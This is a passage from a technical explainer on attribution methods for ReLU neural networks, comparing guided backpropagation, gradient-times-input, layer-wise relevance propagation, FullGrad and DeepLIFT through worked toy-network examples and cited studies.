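| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (0, −0.2) | (0.1, −0.2) | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) |

Guided backpropagation gives zero on both original networks because their hidden units are inactive. In Network A, the backward signal from the output is 0.2. Because this is positive, the deconvolutional rule passes it on and multiplies it by the weights 1 and 2 to get (0.2, 0.4).

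The rule correctly gives x2 twice the value of x1, but it ignores whether the unit is active. It returns (0.2, 0.4) for any input to Network A, including the reference itself, and would do so even if the bias were −10 and the unit were dead. The values are also too large to be contributions. Multiplying each value by its input's change of −1 gives a total of −0.6, but the output fell by only 0.4, because the pre-activation fell by 3, from 2 to −1, while the unit's activation fell by only 2.

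In Network B the returning signal is −1, so both modified rules block it and give zero at (1, 1). They also give zero at (0.3, 0.3), where the unit is active and the plain gradient is (1, 1). The modified rules are worse than the plain gradient on this network because they miss inputs that raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it, even before the output saturates.

The results in a larger network also depend on which ReLUs the rule modifies. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested both rules in two variants, one modifying every ReLU and the other modifying only those in the convolutional layers. In the second variant, the fully connected layers use the ordinary gradient, so an inactive unit there blocks the signal even under the deconvolutional rule.

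### Is a zero gradient wrong?

One could defend the gradient map's zeros as correct, because the derivative of Network A at (−1, −1) is zero. Raising x1 alone by up to 1, or x2 alone by up to 0.5, leaves the output at exactly 0.1. The zeros are accurate and useful for someone who wants to know whether a tiny perturbation could change the output.

The reply is correct about sensitivity but not about contribution. The output fell by 0.4, so contributions of 0 and 0 cannot be complete, because they add up to 0. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* calls it counterintuitive that a zero gradient leads to a zero attribution, but this is counterintuitive only if the attribution is supposed to measure a contribution.

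Sarpong and Commey list a common requirement that any feature that changes the prediction must receive a nonzero attribution, and they note that saliency maps can violate it. The requirement is usually called "sensitivity", which is confusing because it concerns how much a feature contributes to the prediction. The derivative fails it because it measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense, which is how the output responds to a small change in the input.

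Even as a measure of sensitivity, the gradient only describes the effect of changes too small to switch a ReLU on or off. In Network A, x2 needs the least change of any pixel to affect the output. It has to rise by just over 0.5, while x1 has to rise by more than 1. The gradient is zero for both.

Higher derivatives don't solve this. Pramanik and colleagues propose adding second derivatives to attributions for language models, but in their own ReLU example the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero. Near (−1, −1), Network A is identical to a network that always outputs 0.1. All their derivatives are the same there, so no calculation confined to a small enough neighbourhood can show whether the inputs lowered the output by 0.4 or had no effect. Sarpong and Commey likewise conclude that any purely local method is vulnerable to saturation. Measuring the contribution requires information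 from outside that neighbourhood, such as the unit's activation on the reference or the gradients along a path from the reference to the image.

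## Multiplying the gradient by the input

The investment example turned rates into contributions by multiplying each rate by the amount invested. Gradient-times-input does the same with pixels. It gives pixel i the attribution

A_i = x_i·∂S_c/∂x_i

The method takes about as much computation as a saliency map, because it adds only one multiplication for each number in the image array. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended it in 2016 as an easy improvement on saliency maps, although they preferred DeepLIFT. For colour images, they summed the products over the three channels at each pixel. This keeps the signs, which Simonyan and colleagues had dropped by taking the largest absolute value across the channels.

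### Estimating the effect of setting a pixel to zero

Setting pixel i to 0 changes it by −x_i. If the other pixels stay fixed, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

S_c(x with x_i = 0) ≈ S_c(x) − x_i·∂S_c/∂x_i

The attribution is therefore an estimate of how far the logit would drop. Occlusion with a value of 0 measures the same drop exactly, but needs a forward pass for every pixel. Setting all the pixels to 0 together gives

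S_c(x) − S_c(0) ≈ Σ_i x_i·∂S_c/∂x_i

So the method has an implicit reference, an image of all zeros, even though nobody runs that image through the network.

The estimate assumes that the slope at the image holds all the way to zero, so it can fail if a ReLU switches on or off along the way. The toy network from the first section, S = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 4·ReLU(1 − x), has a logit of 4 at x = 0 and shows how far off the estimate can be:

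| x | Logit | Derivative | Gradient-times-input | True change from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 | −4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

At x = 0.4, the same ReLU is active as at x = 0, so the estimate is exact. At x = 0.75, the left-hand ReLU has switched on and the estimate has the wrong sign. At x = 2, the case from the first section, the estimate is more than twice the true change.

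### What the pixel's value adds

Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) write that the product is often preferable to the gradient alone because it uses the "sign and strength" of the input. For example, two pixels with the same derivative of 0.5 but values of 0.1 and 0.9 have attributions of 0.05 and 0.45, while a saliency map would show them as equally bright.

The sign of the input helps with the white ball and the dark ball, whose derivatives have opposite signs. If the pixel values are centred on zero, the white ball's values and derivatives are both positive, and the dark ball's are both negative. The product is positive in both cases, so both balls count as evidence for "ball".

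The drawback is that a pixel with a value of 0 always gets an attribution of 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black pixels have a value of 0, the map can never highlight the ball, however much the classifier relies on it.

### Does the map just show the image again?

Smilkov and colleagues found that multiplying by the image made maps simpler and sharper, but they could not tell how much of the sharpness came from the image. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the derivative is 0.5 at all of them. The products are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the map has an edge that comes entirely from the image.

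In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, block by block from the logits down. In the gradient-times-input map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar to the original if they ignored signs, but with signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

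Adebayo and colleagues got a similar result by training networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training images, but their maps still clearly showed the digit, with changes mainly in the signs of the values. In a simpler experiment without a network, they multiplied an input by random numbers in place of the gradient. The structure of the input dominated the product, especially for sparse images such as digits, where most pixels are 0 and stay 0 when multiplied.

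These results show that a recognisable bird in the map is no evidence that the classifier used the bird, but they don't show that the attributions are wrong. In a linear model with random weights, w_i·x_i is exactly what pixel i contributes to the output, and a map of these contributions would also resemble the image, because pixels with a value of 0 contribute nothing. Smilkov and colleagues and Ancona and colleagues both defend the multiplication as a measure of contributions. When the network changed, the signs in the map changed most, which suggests that the map should be shown with its signs.

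### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the logit backward through the network. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, until the relevance reaches the pixels. This method does not seem to involve gradients.

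The main requirement is conservation, meaning that relevance adds up to the same total in every layer. Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone permits implausible answers. For example, a rule could divide a positive output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. Every pixel would then count as evidence for the class, even those that lowered the output.

Their basic rule instead divides a unit's relevance in the same proportions as its pre-activation. If unit i has activation a_i and unit j has pre-activation z_j = Σ_i w_ji·a_i + b_j, then

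R_i = Σ_j (w_ji·a_i / z_j)·R_j

The bias b_j absorbs the remaining fraction, b_j / z_j, so relevance is conserved only if the count includes what the biases absorb.

In Network A, o = 0.1 + 0.2·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2), the hidden unit is active at (1, 1). Its pre-activation and activation are both 5, so the output is 1.1. Of this output, 0.2 × 5 = 1 comes from the hidden unit and 0.1 from the final bias, so LRP assigns the hidden unit a relevance of 1. The unit's pre-activation is the sum of 1 from x1, 2 from x2 and 2 from its bias, so LRP divides the relevance into 0.2 for x1, 0.4 for x2 and 0.4 for the bias. The gradient at (1, 1) is (0.2, 0.4) and both inputs are 1, so gradient-times-input gives x1 and x2 the same values as LRP.

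### Why the two methods agree in a ReLU network

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that the agreement is general. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs:

S = Σ_j v_j·a_j + c, where a_j = ReLU(z_j) and z_j = Σ_i w_ji·x_i + b_j

The logit starts with a relevance equal to its own value, S. Since S is also the denominator in the rule, it cancels, and hidden unit j receives

R_j = (v_j·a_j / S)·S = v_j·a_j

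Applying the rule again gives the relevance of pixel i:

R_i = Σ_j (w_ji·x_i / z_j)·v_j·a_j = x_i·Σ_j w_ji·(a_j / z_j)·v_j

An active ReLU has a_j = z_j, so its activation cancels and the ratio a_j / z_j is 1. An inactive ReLU has an activation of 0 and a negative pre-activation, so the ratio is 0. The ratio therefore always equals the ReLU's derivative, and the sum over j is the chain rule for ∂S/∂x_i. The result is

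R_i = x_i·∂S/∂x_i

which is gradient-times-input. In a deeper network the same cancellation happens at every hidden layer. Max-pooling does not disturb it, because LRP sends all the relevance to the unit with the largest activation, as backpropagation does with the derivative.

Ancona and colleagues proved by induction over the layers that, for any nonlinear function f, the basic LRP rule is gradient-times-input with f(z)/z in place of f′(z) at each unit. f(z)/z and f′(z) are equal for a ReLU, but not for most smooth functions.

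### Conditions and other LRP rules

The proof requires the denominator to include the bias. If the denominator omits it, the whole output of 1.1 in Network A at (1, 1) is split between x1 and x2, which receive about 0.37 and 0.73 instead of 0.2 and 0.4.

The proof also ignores the stabiliser, a small number ε that Bach and colleagues add to the size of the denominator. Without it, dividing by a pre-activation close to zero would produce huge relevances. The equivalence is exact only as ε tends to zero, and a large ε absorbs a lot of relevance. With ε = 1, the two inputs to Network A would receive relevances of only about 0.09 and 0.17.

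Such large values do occur in practice. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of classifiers for tissue images, used ε = 1 in the fully connected layer. In the convolutional layers it used a different rule from Bach and colleagues, the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative terms separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α·z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β·z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻)·R_j, with α + β = 1

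In this rule, z_ij is the term w_ji·a_i, and the signs + and − mark the positive and negative parts of the terms and of their sum. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1 to its pre-activation. The basic rule assigns these inputs relevances of 3 and −1, while the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 assigns them 2 and 0. The equivalence with gradient-times-input therefore does not extend to the αβ-rule, so a criticism of gradient-times-input does not automatically apply to every LRP map.

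Some of the other rules exist because of the problem with zero-valued pixels. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls it an obvious sign of bias that the basic rule with a stabiliser can never give zero-valued inputs any relevance. It repeats advice to use special rules at the input layer and the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in layers with ReLUs.

Bach and colleagues had presented LRP as different from partial derivatives and Taylor series because its rules do not require a differentiable network. That is true of LRP in general, but in a ReLU network the basic rule uses only quantities that backpropagation already computes. Shrikumar and colleagues relied on this in 2017 when they used gradient-times-input in their experiments instead of LRP, because they knew of no LRP implementation for graphics processors.

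*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) extended the result to Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method that derives relevance rules from a separate Taylor expansion at each layer. Each expansion starts from a "root point" that the user must choose. The paper proved that if the root points do not change when the layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from its root point, plus the relevance at that point. If the root point is zero and has no relevance, the result is again gradient-times-input. The paper notes that Deep Taylor Decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient.

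### Inactive units still give zero

The multiplication comes after the backward pass, so it cannot restore a gradient that an inactive ReLU has blocked. The gradients of Network A at (−1, −1) and of Network B, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), at (1, 1) are zero, so the products are zero too. These networks show that Shrikumar and colleagues are right to state in their 2017 paper that the product does not address saturation, although Adebayo and colleagues say that it can.

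The product improves on the gradient for the version of Network A with a second ReLU. The gradient at (−1, −1) is (−0.1, 0) and the product is (0.1, 0). The value for x1 matches the occlusion result, and its positive sign shows that x1 raised the output through the second ReLU. But x2 still gets zero, even though occlusion shows that it matters more than x1.

In Network B, the method works until the output saturates. At (0.49, 0.49), each input gets 0.49, and together they add up to the output of 0.98, but at (0.51, 0.51) both get 0.

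### A jump at the threshold

The attributions can also jump when a unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this in 2017 with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10:

y = ReLU(x − 10)

| x | Output | Attribution to x | Attribution to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | −10 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | −10 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Just below x = 10, multiplying the gradient by the input gives x an attribution of zero. At x = 10 + e, for any small positive e, it gives x an attribution of 10 + e and the bias an attribution of −10. The attributions jump even though the output rises continuously from zero to e. DeepLIFT would give x an attribution of e.

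The jump occurs because the method extends the slope at x = 10.01 back to 0, as if the unit were active over that whole range. For most of that range, x is below 10 and has no effect on the output.

A unit without a bias can also produce a jump. For the unit ReLU(x1 − x2), as x1 rises from 4.99 to 5.01 with x2 fixed at 5, the attributions change from (0, 0) to (5.01, −5). The new values add up to the correct output of 0.01, but on a map they would appear as one strongly positive pixel and one strongly negative pixel.

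### Where the biases go

The −10 in the table is needed to make the attributions add up. For a ReLU network without biases, the products alone are enough:

S(x) = Σ_i x_i·∂S/∂x_i

This holds because doubling every pixel in such a network doubles every pre-activation, and so doubles the logit. With biases this is no longer true, unless the biases double as well. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, therefore treat each bias as an additional input, which gives

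S(x) = Σ_i x_i·∂S/∂x_i + Σ_m b_m·∂S/∂b_m

where m runs over all the biases in the network. A bias enters its unit's pre-activation directly, so ∂S/∂b_m is the derivative of the logit with respect to that pre-activation, which backpropagation computes anyway. In a convolutional layer, where many units share a bias, their derivatives add up. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) reaches the same kind of formula by writing out a network layer by layer. The result is one term for the input and one for each layer that has biases.

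For Network A at (1, 1), the inputs contribute 0.2 and 0.4, the hidden bias contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the final bias contributes 0.1. These add up to the output of 1.1. The same four values appeared in the LRP calculation.

The formula also shows when gradient-times-input is complete. The attributions add up to S(x) minus the bias terms, while completeness requires a total of S(x) − S(0), where S(0) is the output on the all-zero reference. The attributions are therefore complete if the bias terms at x add up to S(0). For Network A, S(0) is 0.5. The bias terms add up to 0.5 at (1, 1), so the attributions there are complete, but they add up to only 0.1 at (−1, −1), so the attributions there are not.

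*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes saturation as the case in which bias terms supply a substantial part of the output. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the largest biases in practical networks are often implicit ones that come from batch normalisation layers. These layers shift and rescale activations using averages collected during training. The averages are fixed after training, so the shift then acts as a bias.

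In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) arranges the terms in a table with a row for each class, a column for each pixel value and a final column for all the biases combined. Each row adds up to that class's logit. Armenta compared the tables for ordinary images with those for adversarially altered copies in three large photograph classifiers. The median squared ratio of the change in the logits to the change in the table was at most 0.23, so the table typically moved at least twice as far as the logits. Much of the change in the attributions therefore cancelled out in the sums, as it does for ReLU(x1 − x2). Armenta does not claim that the table explains a prediction well, and credits the formula behind it to earlier work, including that of Srinivas and Fleuret.

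### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that leaving out the biases is a problem for any map with one number per pixel. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, the network is a linear function with one weight for each of its D pixel values and a constant that combines the effects of the biases. The function therefore has D + 1 numbers, but a map has only D. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 have the same gradient, although their outputs differ by 4.

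They prove that, in general, no such map can both stay constant while the same ReLUs are active, as the gradient does, and contain enough information, together with the image, to recover the output. They call the second property completeness, though it is a looser requirement than having the attributions add up. In a network with biases, gradient-times-input has neither property, because it changes with the pixel values and omits the constant term that the biases contribute to the output.

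Their solution is to keep the bias terms as additional numbers alongside the gradient. For convolutional networks they also turn these terms into a picture, called FullGrad. A convolutional filter has the same bias b at every position in the image, but the derivative with respect to the pre-activation differs from position to position. The values b·∂S/∂z therefore form a small map for each filter, and each value reflects a patch of the image instead of a single pixel. FullGrad adds these maps to the gradient-times-input map:

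FullGrad(x) = ψ(x·∂S/∂x) + Σ_filters ψ(b·∂S/∂z)

The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. These steps make the picture clearer, but the maps no longer add up exactly to the network's output. Absolute values remove the signs, and rescaling gives a map with tiny values as much weight as one with large values. FullGrad also omits the biases of fully connected layers, because they have no position in the image.

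Srinivas and Fleuret compared FullGrad with other saliency methods on a photograph classifier by blacking out the pixels that each method ranked lowest. The output changed least with FullGrad, so its lowest-ranked pixels did matter little. They chose the lowest-ranked pixels because blacking out the highest-ranked ones had not distinguished several methods from choosing pixels at random. Random black dots create so many artificial edges that they confuse the classifier by themselves. In another test, on small photographs, they removed the highest-ranked pixels and trained a new classifier on what was left. Its accuracy fell furthest when FullGrad had chosen the pixels.

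Both tests compared FullGrad with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late convolutional layer. Neither test included gradient-times-input, so they do not show how much the bias terms add to it. The results also depend on ψ. FullGrad did badly on a task that involved turning an 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, where signs matter. A version that kept the signs did much better on that task but worse on the other two tests.

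Adding the bias terms does not solve the problem of inactive units. At (−1, −1), the terms for Network A are

- x1: −1 × 0 = 0
- x2: −1 × 0 = 0
- hidden bias: 2 × 0.2 × 0 = 0
- final bias: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The inactive ReLU makes the derivative zero for its own bias as well as for the inputs, so the entire output of 0.1 goes to the final bias. The same happens in Network B at (1, 1), where the final bias gets the whole output of 1. A FullGrad map would be blank for both networks, because neither has a convolutional layer whose biases could contribute to it.

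Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a one-input version of Network B, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, and accept this result. They argue that crediting the biases is better than relying on a reference, because a reference makes the input attributions depend on the user's choice. Their account of the output is correct, since Network A outputs 0.1 when its only hidden unit is off, and that 0.1 is the final bias. But someone who asks why the output is 0.1 instead of 0.5 learns nothing from it about x1 and x2, and would get the same four numbers if the hidden unit were dead.

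Repeating the calculation on the reference gives the hidden bias a contribution of 0.4, which accounts for the drop but does not divide it between x1 and x2.

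## How DeepLIFT compares each unit with a reference

At (−1, −1), the hidden unit of Network A is inactive and the output is 0.4 lower than on the reference. DeepLIFT divides this drop between x1 and x2 by comparing the unit's values on the image with its values on the reference. Its backward pass works like backpropagation, but replaces each ReLU's derivative with a ratio of two differences.

### The five steps

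A superscript 0 marks a value computed on the reference input, and Δ marks the difference from that value, so Δz = z − z⁰.

1. Run the reference through the network and store the pre-activation z⁰ and activation a⁰ of every unit.
2. Run the image through the network and store z and a for every unit.
3. Subtract, to get Δz and Δa for every unit and Δx for every pixel.
4. Start at the chosen logit with a value of 1 and work back towards the pixels. Multiply by the weight at each connection and by Δa/Δz at each ReLU, and add up the values wherever several paths meet.
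5. Multiply the value that arrives at each pixel by that pixel's Δx. The result is the pixel's attribution.

DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for a saliency map. If many images share a reference, the forward pass on the reference only has to run once.

### Completeness at every layer

Let t be the unit to explain, usually a logit, and let x_1 to x_n be a set of units that together determine t. They could be all the pixels, or all the units in one hidden layer. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(x_i, t) and requires that

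Σ_i C(x_i, t) = Δt

This property is called completeness, and it applies to hidden layers as well as to the pixels. In the version of Network A with a second ReLU, the first hidden unit contributes −0.4 to the output and the second contributes 0.1. The total is −0.3, so the contributions of x1 and x2 must also add up to −0.3.

DeepLIFT assigns no contribution to biases, because a bias has the same value on the image and on the reference. LRP and the formula of Srinivas and Fleuret do assign part of the output to biases. Biases still affect DeepLIFT's result indirectly, since they help determine which units are active on the reference.

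### Multipliers and their chain rule

The value that DeepLIFT passes back is the multiplier, which is a contribution divided by the input's difference from its reference value:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

If x is 3 below its reference value and this difference contributes −2 to the change in t, its multiplier is −2/−3, or 2/3. The multiplier takes in the whole change from the reference to the image, unlike a derivative, which describes only a very small change around the image.

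Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. If the units y_j lie between x and t, then

m(x, t) = Σ_j m(x, y_j)·m(y_j, t)

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues proved this from an assumption they called linear composition:

C(x, t) = Σ_j [C(x, y_j) / Δy_j]·C(y_j, t)

In words, if x accounts for a third of the change in y_j, it inherits a third of y_j's contribution to t. Dividing both sides by Δx and moving the denominators gives

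C(x, t) / Δx = Σ_j [C(x, y_j) / Δx]·[C(y_j, t) / Δy_j]

Each of these fractions is a multiplier, so this is the chain rule.

The chain rule also preserves completeness. Suppose that contributions are complete from the x_i to each y_j, and from the y_j to t. Then

Σ_i m(x_i, t)·Δx_i = Σ_j m(y_j, t)·[Σ_i m(x_i, y_j)·Δx_i] = Σ_j m(y_j, t)·Δy_j = Δt

The same argument, applied one layer at a time, extends completeness from the logit down to the pixels.

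DeepLIFT's chain rule is a choice, unlike the chain rule in calculus, which is a fact about derivatives. Linear composition is only one of many ways to pass contributions back through the network while preserving their total. The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues therefore presents the rule as a definition that is consistent with completeness.

### The Linear rule and the Rescale rule

With the chain rule in place, DeepLIFT only needs a multiplier for each single operation in the network.

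The Linear rule covers weighted sums, and so all fully connected and convolutional layers. If z = Σ_i w_i·x_i + b, the bias cancels in the subtraction and

Δz = Σ_i w_i·Δx_i

The contribution of x_i is w_i·Δx_i and its multiplier is w_i, the same as the derivative.

The Rescale rule covers functions with a single input, such as the ReLU. Because z is the only input, completeness leaves no choice. The whole change Δa must come from Δz, so

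m(z, a) = Δa / Δz

What does involve a choice is applying this one ratio to all of the unit's inputs alike. If x1 supplied a third of the change in the pre-activation, it gets a third of the change in the activation. (The RevealCancel rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues added in 2017, allows different multipliers for positive and negative contributions.)

For a ReLU there are four cases:

| Unit on the reference | Unit on the image | Rescale multiplier | Derivative at the image |
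|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | z⁰ / (z⁰ − z) | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | z / (z − z⁰) | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the multiplier is the average slope of the ReLU between z⁰ and z, which equals the fraction of that interval over which the unit is active. A unit that has switched off, as in the second row, therefore has a nonzero multiplier even though its gradient is zero. In the third row, the multiplier is less than the gradient of 1, because a unit that has only just switched on has hardly changed its output. By the earlier estimate for untrained networks, about a quarter of the ReLUs would fall into each row, so DeepLIFT would treat half of them differently from the gradient.

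The 2016 paper has a separate rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. The rule splits the line from reference to image into segments according to which function is largest, and averages the weights of those functions in proportion to the segments' lengths. A ReLU outputs the larger of z and 0, so the maxout rule applies to it too and gives the same multipliers as the Linear and Rescale rules together.

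### When the difference is close to zero

The ratio Δa/Δz is undefined when the image and the reference give the same pre-activation, and rounding errors can distort it when the two pre-activations are almost equal. The ratio approaches the ordinary derivative as Δz shrinks, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative in these cases. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, does so when |Δz| is below 10⁻¹⁰.

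The choice of multiplier affects the attributions even when the unit's output has not changed. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The pre-activation is 2 in both cases, so Δz = 0 and Δa = 0. Using the derivative, which is 1, as the multiplier gives x1 a contribution of 1 and x2 a contribution of −1. A multiplier of 0 would give both inputs a contribution of 0. Both pairs of contributions sum to Δa, but only the first shows that two effects cancelled.

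### Network A and Network B

Network A is o = 0.1 + 0.2·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2). From the reference to the input (−1, −1), its pre-activation falls from 2 to −1 and its activation falls from 2 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore

Δa / Δz = (−2) / (−3) = 2/3

The chain rule multiplies this by the weights on either side:

m(x1, o) = 1 × 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.133

m(x2, o) = 2 × 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.267

Both inputs have changed by −1, so their contributions are −0.133 and −0.267, which add up to the drop of 0.4. The factor is 2/3 because the unit switches off two thirds of the way to (−1, −1), so the last third makes no difference. The deconvolutional rule lacks this factor, so its values were too large.

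Network B is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2). At (1, 1) the pre-activation has fallen from 1 to −1 and the activation from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input also has a multiplier of 0.5 and contributes 0.5. In this example, the 2017 paper contrasts the multiplier of −1 from the hidden unit to the output with a derivative of zero. This seems to be a slip, since that derivative is also −1 and the zero derivative is the one across the ReLU.

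In the version of Network A with the added term 0.1·ReLU(−x1), the second unit's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1 and so does its activation. Its multiplier is 1, and through it x1 contributes

−1 × 1 × 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1

The total for x1 is −0.133 + 0.1 = −0.033, while x2 still has −0.267.

| Method | Network A at (−1, −1) | Network A with the added ReLU at (−1, −1) | Network B at (1, 1) | Network B at (0.3, 0.3) |
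|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (−0.133, −0.267) | (−0.033, −0.267) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Change in output | −0.4 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |

In every column, DeepLIFT's attributions add up to the value in the bottom row. The gradient-times-input attributions do so only in the last column, where the hidden unit is active on both the image and the reference.

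Shrikumar's laboratory published software for the method, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*. According to its documentation, which the software index ecosyste.ms reproduces, a negative score means that the input pushed the output below its value on the reference, not that the input is unimportant. In Network A, for example, x2 has the most negative score and had the largest effect.

### Is the split fair?

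Completeness fixes the total of −0.4 for Network A but not how that total is divided. The Rescale rule divides it into one third and two thirds, but other rules are also reasonable.

In game theory, the Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could change from their reference values to their actual ones. If x1 changes first in Network A, the output falls by 0.2, and by another 0.2 when x2 follows. If x2 changes first, the output falls by 0.4, and x1 then has no effect. The Shapley values are therefore −0.1 for x1 and −0.3 for x2. Shrikumar and colleagues, citing earlier work by Lundberg and Lee, describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to Shapley values. The approximation is fairly close in Network A and exact in Network B at (1, 1), where both methods give each input 0.5.

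In the version with the added ReLU, however, the sign of x1's attribution depends on the method. Occlusion gives x1 a value of 0.1, DeepLIFT gives −0.033, and the Shapley value is exactly 0. All three methods attribute 0.1 to x1 for its effect through the second ReLU, but they assign it different shares of the effect of switching off the first one, which x2 could have done alone. Small attributions like this one are the most likely to have a different sign under another method, so it would be unwise to base an explanation on them.

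### The jump at the threshold

DeepLIFT also removes the jump that gradient-times-input produced for the unit ReLU(x − 10). With a reference of 0, the pre-activation at x = 10 + e has risen from −10 to e, a difference of 10 + e. The activation has risen from 0 to e. The multiplier is e/(10 + e), and the contribution is

(10 + e) × e/(10 + e) = e

So at x = 10.01 the attribution is 0.01, the same as the output.

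Any complete method must give this answer, because x is the only input. A unit with two inputs is a harder test. For the earlier example of ReLU(x1 − x2) with x2 fixed at 5, DeepLIFT with a reference of (0, 0) gives attributions that jump from (0, 0) to (5.01, −5), the same jump as gradient-times-input. The pre-activation on the reference is 0, so the multiplier is 0 for any negative pre-activation and 1 for any positive one.

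Shrikumar and colleagues claim only that DeepLIFT avoids jumps caused by bias terms, and the unit in this example has no bias. Adding a small bias would not help much. With ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.01), the attribution to x1 no longer jumps, but it still goes from 0.04 to 5 as x1 rises from 4 to 5.

More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference is equivalent to LRP, and so to gradient-times-input. Every pre-activation on the reference is then 0, so the Rescale multiplier equals the derivative. With this reference, DeepLIFT can therefore improve on gradient-times-input only because of the network's biases. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that biases are often nonzero in practice.

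### Units that are inactive on both

If a unit is inactive on both the reference and the image, its Rescale multiplier is 0 and nothing passes back through it, which is correct for a dead unit.

The Rescale rule works less well when one input keeps another from activating the unit. One example is ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 3). The pre-activation is −1 in both cases, so the unit is inactive each time and both inputs get a contribution of 0. But if x2 had stayed at 0, the pre-activation would have been 2 and the unit would have been active. The contributions therefore don't show that x2 kept x1 from activating the unit.

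Shrikumar and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in this zero. If a pre-activation below the threshold is only noise, such as a weak chance match to a filter's pattern, the inputs that caused it should not appear in the explanation.

### Max-pooling

A max-pooling unit has several inputs, so the Rescale rule does not cover it. The 2016 paper gives the whole change in its output to the input that is largest on the image. For an input x to a pooling unit y, the multiplier is

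m(x, y) = Δy / Δx if x is the largest input on the image, and 0 otherwise

For example, suppose a max-pooling unit has two inputs with values (0, 4) on the reference and (5, 1) on the image. Its output rises from 4 to 5. The left-hand input rises by 5, so its multiplier is 1/5 and its contribution is 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

The rule fails if a different input was largest on the reference and the output has fallen. Suppose the values are (3, 5) on the reference and (3, 1) on the image. The output falls from 5 to 3 because the right-hand input fell. But the left-hand input is now the largest, so the rule would assign it a contribution of −2. Since its value has not changed, the multiplier would be −2 divided by 0.

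Ties cause a different problem. If four neighbouring ReLUs feed a pooling unit and all are off, they tie for the largest activation at 0. Taken literally, the rule would give the full change to each of them and count it four times. The paper suggests using the software's own gradient to pick out the largest input, which avoids this problem if the software sends the gradient to only one of the tied inputs.

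The 2017 paper has no rule for max-pooling and lists it as an open question. Ancona and colleagues use the ordinary gradient at pooling layers, as the public DeepLIFT software did at the time. The contributions are complete if all the inputs to a pooling unit have the same value on the reference. They usually do with a plain black reference, because the inputs come from one filter applied at neighbouring positions. Completeness can fail with other references. In the example with (0, 4) and (5, 1), the ordinary gradient gives the left-hand input a multiplier of 1 and a contribution of 5, although the output rose by only 1. According to the kundajelab documentation, this problem has not been serious in practice.

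If the pooling unit's output has risen, Captum's current code credits the input that is largest on the image. If the output has fallen, it credits the input that was largest on the reference. When the inputs are (3, 5) on the reference and (3, 1) on the image, the right-hand input therefore gets a multiplier of (−2)/(−4) = 0.5 and a contribution of −2. The divisor is never zero, because the credited input must have changed in the same direction as the output.

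### DeepLIFT as a modified gradient

The first implementation of DeepLIFT required a special version of every layer. Ancona and colleagues showed that ordinary backpropagation can do the work with a single change. Their result, for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, is

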